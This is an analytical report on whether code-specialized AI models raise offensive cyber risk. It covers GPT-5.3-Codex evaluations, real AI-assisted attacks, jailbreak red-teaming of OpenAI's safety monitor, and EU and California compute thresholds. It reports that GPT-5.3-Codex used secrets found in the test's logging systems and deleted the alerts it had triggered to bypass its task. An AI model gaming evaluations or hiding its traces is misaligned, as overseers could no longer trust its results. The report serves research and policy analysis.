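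In these results, GPT-5.2-Codex had no clear advantage over GPT-5.2 in attack, but this is only weak evidence that coding skill doesn't help, because the extra training barely improved coding either. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering problems, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 56.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, they scored 64.0% and 62.2%. GPT-5.2 had evidently received a lot of software training already.

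### What changed with GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on GPT-5.2-Codex much more in some kinds of tasks than in others. The table compares the two models at the same reasoning setting, using OpenAI's figures.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 38.2% | 64.7% |
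| Security contests | 67.4% | 77.6% |

Contest scores and skill at operating a computer both rose, while skill at changing code in large projects stayed nearly the same. If coding training improved hacking here, it probably did so by making the model a better agent, not by improving the code it writes. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to find vulnerabilities, which could explain the contest gain on its own.

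The cyber range results also suggest better agent skills. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one of the newly passed scenarios, the model had to control a machine over an unreliable connection. According to the card, the attack was simple to plan, but carrying it out took many attempts and a lot of waiting. In another, the model had to detect that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses the exploit required.

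In two scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets in the test's logging systems and used them to bypass the intended task. In one of these, it deleted the alerts it had set off and then collected the flag. After OpenAI fixed these weaknesses in the test, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, saw similar persistence when it used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for new bugs in real software. The model was still producing new findings after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that it failed to reason coherently across stages or to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong, and that it was "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex overall. On OpenAI's own cyber range, however, it clearly outperformed both.

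### What High capability means

OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

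OpenAI's December 2025 post worded the standard for High differently. It described a High model as one that can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model could meet this version without meeting the framework's, because assisting with an attack requires less capability than automating one.

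OpenAI sets a threshold on each of its three tests to decide whether a model might be High. A model must pass all three to be High, but passing doesn't prove that it is, because the tests leave out much of a real attack. For example, the cyber range has no defenders who might notice the model and stop it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

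OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), although the model's system card states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

OpenAI's classification of GPT-5.3-Codex as High may have depended on a very small difference. OpenAI had not treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High because it was not consistent enough, and the score on CVE-Bench, the company's test of consistency, rose only from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three of 102 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex improved far more on the cyber range, but the change of label alone is weak evidence of how much more dangerous it was than its predecessor.

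### The safeguards that followed

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help with most security questions but to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as those for malware or stolen passwords. In a separate monitoring system, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then assesses how risky they are. Users who often need advanced security functions have to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show signs of malicious use.

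At launch, OpenAI also sent some high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes as less capable in cybersecurity. Irregular's results cast some doubt on this safeguard, since GPT-5.2 did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories. But GPT-5.2 did worse on OpenAI's cyber range, so the switch may still have made long attacks harder.

On a deliberately hard set of examples, the monitor caught 88.8% of the model's risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI accepts the false alarms to miss fewer dangerous exchanges.

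OpenAI then paid for testing to find the monitor's weaknesses before attackers did. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get prohibited help with every request in a test set. They found six that worked on all six test requests and 14 that worked on at least four. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, this jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. OpenAI argues that the remaining risk is acceptable because such methods are hard to find and because it can still detect and ban the people who use them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot detect and ban users in this way.

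### Codex merges into the general models

GPT-5.3-Codex was already hard to classify as a code model. OpenAI described it as combining the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. It and GPT-5.2 both scored 70.9% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. It also had no direct general-purpose counterpart, because OpenAI never released a GPT-5.3 Thinking model for general reasoning.

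One month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presented GPT-5.4 as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. It described the threat in the same way as the GPT-5.3-Codex card, but OpenAI replaced the switch to a weaker model with a system that can block individual messages.

GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and passed 11 cyber-range scenarios, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. But it solved five of the 11 attacks in CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.2 had solved one and GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. GPT-5.4, a general model, was therefore better at the long, branching attacks that both recent Codex models had failed to solve. It was also newer, so this isn't evidence that coding specialization had held them back.

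The next advance also came from a general model. GPT-5.5 completed the British institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 also had the highest average success rate on the institute's expert-level contest tasks, at 71.4%, according to The Decoder. Later in 2026, Irregular compared GLM-5.3 with GPT-6 Astra, not a Codex model.

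By December 2026, OpenAI's separate Codex line appears to have merged into its general line. This inference is based on which models the company and outside testers have treated as OpenAI's strongest, and the company could still release another specialized model.

Since the merger, OpenAI's leading general models have had as much coding practice as a Codex model, and there is no less specialized version to compare them with. Only OpenAI can now test how much specialization adds to attack skill, by training two versions of a model that differ in the amount of coding practice. Moonshot ran a similar experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it varied the security material instead of the coding. The code-specialized category remains more useful for smaller open-weight families such as Qwen-Coder, where developers have released general and code-specialized models side by side.

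## Code models in real attacks

Attackers have used a code-specialized model in at least one real espionage operation. LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team (CERT-UA) described in July 2025, relied on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. But the task was simple enough for most general models, and the much larger campaigns that investigators described in late 2026 ran mainly on general models.

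### LAMEHUG

On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA received reports of suspicious emails to Ukrainian government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry. The attachment contained LAMEHUG, malware that searched the victim's computer for documents and sent them to the attackers. According to a CERT-UA statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes models.

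Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, confirmed the model and the service, and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists the same ones. Google's report adds that the attackers probably used stolen access tokens. It was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

CERT-UA, which is run by the Ukrainian state service SSSCIP, linked the attack to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services, but with only moderate confidence (SSSCIP, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, 2025). Google attributes the malware to APT28 without that caveat.

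The model turned short task descriptions into Windows commands, which LAMEHUG ran to collect information about the computer and copy files. The attackers relied on someone opening the attachment to get onto the computer, so the model played no part in that step. Neither CERT-UA nor Google reports that the model found a vulnerability or wrote an exploit.

A general model could almost certainly have done this. Windows administrators use similar commands every day, and in laboratory tests ChatGPT 3.5, a general model, wrote PowerShell commands with few syntax errors. The attackers didn't need a model, since malware usually contains prewritten commands. Requesting the commands from a model may make the malware harder to recognize, but this doesn't require a code-specialized model.

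Qwen2.5-Coder may still have been slightly more reliable than its general-purpose counterpart. That would have mattered because LAMEHUG ran the model's output without checking it, so a badly formed answer would have failed. But iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* notes that Google's report doesn't confirm that the commands worked reliably.

Google listed five malware families with novel AI features in 2025, and PROMPTSTEAL is the only one for which it names a code-specialized model. PROMPTFLUX used Gemini, Google's general model, to rewrite its own code to avoid detection, which is arguably a harder programming task than PROMPTSTEAL's. Google considered PROMPTFLUX experimental and found that it could not yet compromise a computer. Attackers did use QUIETVAULT in real operations. It searched for passwords and other secrets with AI tools already installed on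 the victim's machine, so its developers evidently cared more about availability than about which model they used.

### Models tuned for offensive security

Some developers fine-tune code models for security work. A well-known example is WhiteRabbitNeo, a family of open-weight models backed by the American company Kindo. Some versions are built on Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder or Qwen2.5-Coder, and others on Meta's general Llama 3 models, so its developers did not treat a code-specialized base as essential.

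There is little independent evidence of WhiteRabbitNeo's skill, and investigators did not name it in any of the attacks described here. It may well be better at hacking than the models it was built on, since fine-tuning on solved challenges has raised other models' contest scores. But that gain would come from the security training.

Attackers also retrain open models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed Russian hackers adapting open models to their intelligence needs instead of building their own. Those needs could include sorting or translating stolen documents as well as breaking into computers.

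Google's researchers found a growing underground market for AI tools advertised as helping with malware and vulnerability research. Advertisements are poor evidence of what the tools can do, and almost every notable tool was also advertised for phishing, where specializing in code helps little.

### The campaigns of autumn 2026

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported a far more ambitious use of AI than LAMEHUG. Vapor Panda, an espionage group linked to China, had used AI agents against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence and semiconductor companies.

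The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, a general model, and on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The group connected them to its targets through ARTEX, an open-source harness for testing network security. One agent divided the work among planners and workers, which recorded what they learned in a shared store. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese. ARTEX can also run models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers (iTnews, *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*), so an attacker can change the model without replacing the rest of the system.

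The agents worked much faster than people. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a person hacking by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026). Much of the campaign's scale therefore came from running many agents at once, which any sufficiently capable model would allow.

CrowdStrike had found ARTEX in attacks on South Korean financial companies earlier that autumn. The suspected attacker, apparently one person in China motivated by money, used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the main model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that this person used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional sessions in Claude Code. Two banks reported breaches, one affecting 25,000 people and the other 40,000.

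Of the models named in these attacks, GLM-5.3 is the closest to a code-specialized one, because Z.ai had trained it further on coding and agent work. But it supplemented DeepSeek, and CrowdStrike's findings don't show which parts of the attack depended on it.

The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that the attacker also asked Claude where to sell stolen data. The attacker ran other companies' models inside Claude Code, so one of those may have answered instead of Claude.

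On 24 November, the NCSC described the same trend in Britain, reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and naming ARTEX as the main harness of concern. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency largely blamed the wide availability of such harnesses and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to models that companies offer only through their own services.

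The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the agents' tools provided nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. If so, these attacks depended more on speed and persistence than on the rare exploit-writing skill that benchmarks such as ExploitBench measure.

### Novices, chatbots and Claude Code

A general model in a coding harness can also do work that many people cannot. In an earlier study, RAND gave capture-the-flag challenges to novices and to people with more technical experience. The participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025. The chatbots had no statistically significant effect on their results.

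RAND's researchers later ran Claude Code on the same challenges, using Anthropic's general models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

No novices took part in this second test. RAND infers that a novice could get the same results. This is plausible given how little the researchers did, but the researchers may have been better than a novice at noticing when a program was stuck. One model also used progress that another model had already made on a target, so it didn't produce every solution entirely by itself.

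The two studies differed in both the model and the way people used it. A chatbot's user has to understand its advice, type the commands and report the errors, whereas Claude Code runs the commands and reads the errors itself. The improvement could come from better models, from removing the person from these steps, or from both. In any case, the attacker would not need a code-specialized model, although Anthropic's general models are also skilled at coding. The challenges also had no active defenders.

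The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic documented a state-sponsored group turning Claude Code into an autonomous attack platform.

### What investigators can see

CERT-UA and Google could identify LAMEHUG's model because the malware had to specify which model it queried. In the South Korean case, the attacker had left session histories and configuration files in folders that anyone could open. Without such evidence, investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

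The use of a code model to help write malware before an attack is especially hard to detect, because the finished program may contain no trace of the model. Attackers may therefore use code-specialized models more than is publicly known. Developers' reports are also incomplete. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring.

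Incident reports rarely include how often attempts fail. CrowdStrike's figures for Vapor Panda are an exception, but they vary greatly with the definition of success. The company confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organizations, fewer than 5% of the targets. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 70% of the targets, roughly 140, were confirmed as compromised or showed evidence of a successful intrusion, which it judged with moderate confidence.

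People contributed to the successful attacks, so even a complete count of successes would not measure the model's skill. In Vapor Panda's attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent old authentication keys that someone had copied from the organization's mail server. The security company Kaspersky found that attackers in a separate campaign, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, broke in by hand before installing an agent. The agent then helped them take over administrator accounts within three to four days.

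Incident reports are also unlikely to show that specialization mattered, because attackers have no reason to try both a code model and its general-purpose counterpart on similar targets.

### Price, availability and refusals

Attackers have several reasons for choosing a model that are unrelated to code specialization. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful, cheap, easy to customize and weakly guarded against misuse. According to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, the firm considered Moonshot's Kimi K3 more powerful but had recorded no attacks using it, and believed hackers found it too expensive to run. These are analysts' judgements, based partly on attackers' scripts and logs, and they don't rule out other motives.

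Price matters because agents process a lot of text. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens. At that volume, each extra dollar per million input tokens adds about $1,400 to the cost of an intrusion, before any discount for repeated text. An attacker with hundreds of targets might reasonably prefer a cheap model that sometimes fails to a better one that costs many times as much. The group may have cut its costs further by running models on its own hardware, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

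Price was probably not the main reason LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder. If the access tokens were stolen, the attackers paid nothing for the model, and they might have obtained access to a general model just as cheaply. Qwen2.5-Coder was well known and easy to access, and Ding and Anderson note that Alibaba's Qwen series is among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Some attackers would choose a Qwen model simply because the models are popular.

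Weak refusals probably mattered little to LAMEHUG either, because its requests resembled ordinary computer administration and even a cautious model might have answered them. For openly malicious work, refusals slow attackers but don't always stop them. Google found that state-backed hackers sometimes got help from Gemini after inventing an innocent reason for asking. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Western models remain in high demand among Chinese hackers, even though their safeguards take much more effort to bypass.

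Attackers who use a company's own service also expose their activity to its staff. One Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and these details helped Google disrupt its operations. Google also disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX. With LAMEHUG, Hugging Face could cancel a stolen token, but the attackers could obtain another or run Qwen2.5-Coder on their own machines. Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence team told Axios that the team was closely watching the malware's reliance on an open model (*AI-powered malware is here*, 2025). The attackers could also have run the general Qwen2.5 themselves, since its weights are public too.

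## Code models under training-compute thresholds

Some AI laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. Developers can estimate a model's operation count before training begins, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. The European Union uses two such thresholds and California uses one. Three well-known open-weight code models exceed the lower EU threshold, but none clearly reaches the higher one, which triggers the duty to assess hacking risks.

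### Thresholds in the EU and California

| Operations | Law | Main consequences for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarize the training data |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Duties for developers of "frontier" models, heaviest for large companies |

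The lower EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the AI Act itself. The guidelines are the Commission's non-binding interpretation of the Act. Under them, a model trained with more than 10²³ operations normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to match the most advanced models and so to pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers of such models must address risks including cyber offence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

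The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules with fines.

The 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023, and pressure to revise it is growing. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In September, Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel predicted that hundreds of models would pass the threshold in the next few years and called for a review, according to a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網,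 *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*. The Commission can change the figure without a new law.

California's law, which dates from September 2025, covers models that are designed for "generality of output", can be adapted to many tasks, and were trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards this total. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

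Amendments to SB 53 removed models below the compute threshold from the bill and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers it covers, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A state department now reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes. Covering a model below the threshold would therefore apparently require new legislation, however good the model was at hacking.

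### Whether a code model is general-purpose

The European Commission counts code as text, so a code model trained with more than 10²³ operations meets its criterion. Its guidelines make an exception for models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The examples, none of which is a code model, include models that transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or model the weather, each trained with 10²⁴ operations.

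A general exception for code models is unlikely. According to the European Commission's earlier answers in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a model can be general-purpose even if its developer tuned it to be particularly good at tasks in one domain. Programming also covers much more varied work than transcription does. Qwen2.5-Coder remained broadly capable, so it would almost certainly count as general-purpose. A model like StarCoder, which BigCode trained from scratch mainly to complete code, is more plausibly narrow.

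California's wording may give developers more room to argue that a code model is not covered, because it refers to what a model is designed for. A company could say that it designed its model only to produce code. That argument would not have fit GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI presented as a model for professional work in general.

The European Commission may regard a code model and its sibling as one model. In its FAQ, the Commission says it treats all versions one developer makes from the same large pretraining run as a single model. On this reading, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder are the same model under the Act, and Alibaba would struggle to claim an exemption for only one of them.

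### Estimating the operations

For a standard language model, the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

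If a developer starts from an existing model, the operations spent on that model count too. Hui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 5.5 trillion tokens, but the general Qwen2.5 had already gone through 18 trillion, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers*. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the sum is:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (23.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁴

The table applies the same method to other code models.

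| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1.04 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² | 1% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 15 billion | about 4.3 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | 35 billion | at least 7.5 trillion | at least 1.6 × 10²⁴ | at least 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32 billion | 23.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 45% |

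The first StarCoder's training compute falls just short of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so an acceptable estimate could put the model on either side of that threshold. The token count usually given for StarCoder2-15B is 4.3 trillion, which implies several passes over a dataset of more than 900 billion tokens. The exact count matters little, because anything above 1.1 trillion would put the model over the threshold.

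Qwen3-Coder is harder to classify under the thresholds because it uses only 35 billion of its 480 billion parameters for each token, and only those add to the operation count. Putting all 480 billion into the formula would give 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU's higher threshold, but the Commission offers the formula only for models that use all their parameters for every token.

The estimate for Qwen3-Coder could also be far too low. It covers only the 7.5 trillion tokens Alibaba announced, but if the company started from an earlier model, that model's training also counts. Alibaba's general Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3-Coder inherited that much training at the same number of active parameters, its total would be about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning, which the estimate leaves out, could then take it over 10²⁵.

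By these estimates, none of these models comes close to California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used about 4.5% of that. All four models came out before August 2025, so any that the EU AI Act covers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The case for exempting code models

Supporters of an exemption can argue that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, as the European Commission itself acknowledges. If two models are trained with the same amount of compute but one is trained mostly on code, that one will probably be less useful for manipulating people or helping with biological weapons. A law that treats both alike regulates the code model for risks it may not pose, and its developer, perhaps a small company or research group, has to pay for compliance.

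The comparisons of sibling models give this position some support. If code training adds little attack skill, a code model would pose about the same cyber risk as a general model of its size, and less risk of every other kind.

However, an exemption at the lower EU threshold would make little difference to many developers. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are already exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

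Some code models may not qualify for this relief because their licences prohibit harmful uses. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a reply to the Commission's consultation that is filed in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that licences restricting how people use a model don't meet the Act's definition of open source. StarCoder's licence includes such a restriction, a ban on creating malware.

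### The case for requiring tests first

The opposing view is that code is the very domain where cyber risk lies. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the Act refers to offensive cyber capabilities, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A code model that is weak in biology may still be able to break into a computer. If it is as good at cyberattacks as its general-purpose counterpart, that is a reason to give both the same cyber duties rather than exempt one.

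An exemption based on a model's domain could also have a perverse result. The EU's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. If a company used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model that could only find and exploit software flaws, it could argue that the model is as narrow as one that plays chess. If that argument succeeded, these rules would not require the company to assess the risk it had built the model to create, though other laws might still apply.

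People who hold this view would therefore exempt a code model only if tests showed that it posed little cyber risk. EU law already has a similar procedure at the higher threshold. A developer who notifies the Commission can argue that its model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones, using actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. The developer has to prove its case, and the duties apply while the Commission decides.

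The European Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for exempting a model. This rule is appropriate for open-weight code models, because users can remove their refusals. But the exemption procedure is based on how advanced a model is overall, and a code model with excellent exploit scores might look less advanced because of poor results on other tests. An exemption for code models would therefore need to depend specifically on attack tests.

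Tests have weaknesses as a legal standard. Full results are available only after the developer has paid for the training. The Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first, and by October 2026 it had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Testing a model only as released would also be too lenient, because further training on 486 solved challenges raised one model's contest score by almost half.

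According to the same consultation reply, capability evaluations are the best measure of a model's generality and capabilities. Compute could still serve as a first filter. Developers whose models exceed the threshold would have to run attack tests, and the results would determine which of them are exempt. This seems better than a blanket exemption because it spares harmless models without relying on the word "Coder" in a name.

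### Models too small for any threshold

Neither position covers small models that are good at offensive cyber tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, about 18 times as many as Qwen2.5-Coder. Yet general-purpose models of that size can already reproduce some of the easier vulnerabilities in CyberGym.

Training an existing model for attack takes far too little compute to reach the thresholds. If the 486 solutions averaged 30,000 tokens each, one pass over them with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If they can't know or estimate that figure, the threshold for a model without systemic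 risk is a third of 10²³ operations. The attack training would use less than one ten-thousandth of that amount.

The one-third rule can also miss code specialization. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on an additional 5.5 trillion tokens, 31% of the number Qwen2.5 had already been trained on. A company other than Alibaba that did the same training would have stayed just under the limit.

Small models can also acquire skill from large ones. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the European Commission doesn't require the developer to count the operations used to train the larger model. The developer must count the operations used to generate private training examples, but generating them may take few operations. Cyber-Zero's training set, for example, held only 9,464 simulated solutions.

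The European Commission can designate individual general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can consider test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A small model with one dangerous skill might not meet that standard, and for an open-weight model the designation could come too late.

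Lowering the threshold would cover more models without sorting them by attack skill. For instance, a threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ operations would cover Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but not the general Qwen2.5-32B, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ to train, unless the Commission treated them as one model. In Kaniewski and colleagues' test, neither model was clearly better at recognizing vulnerable code.
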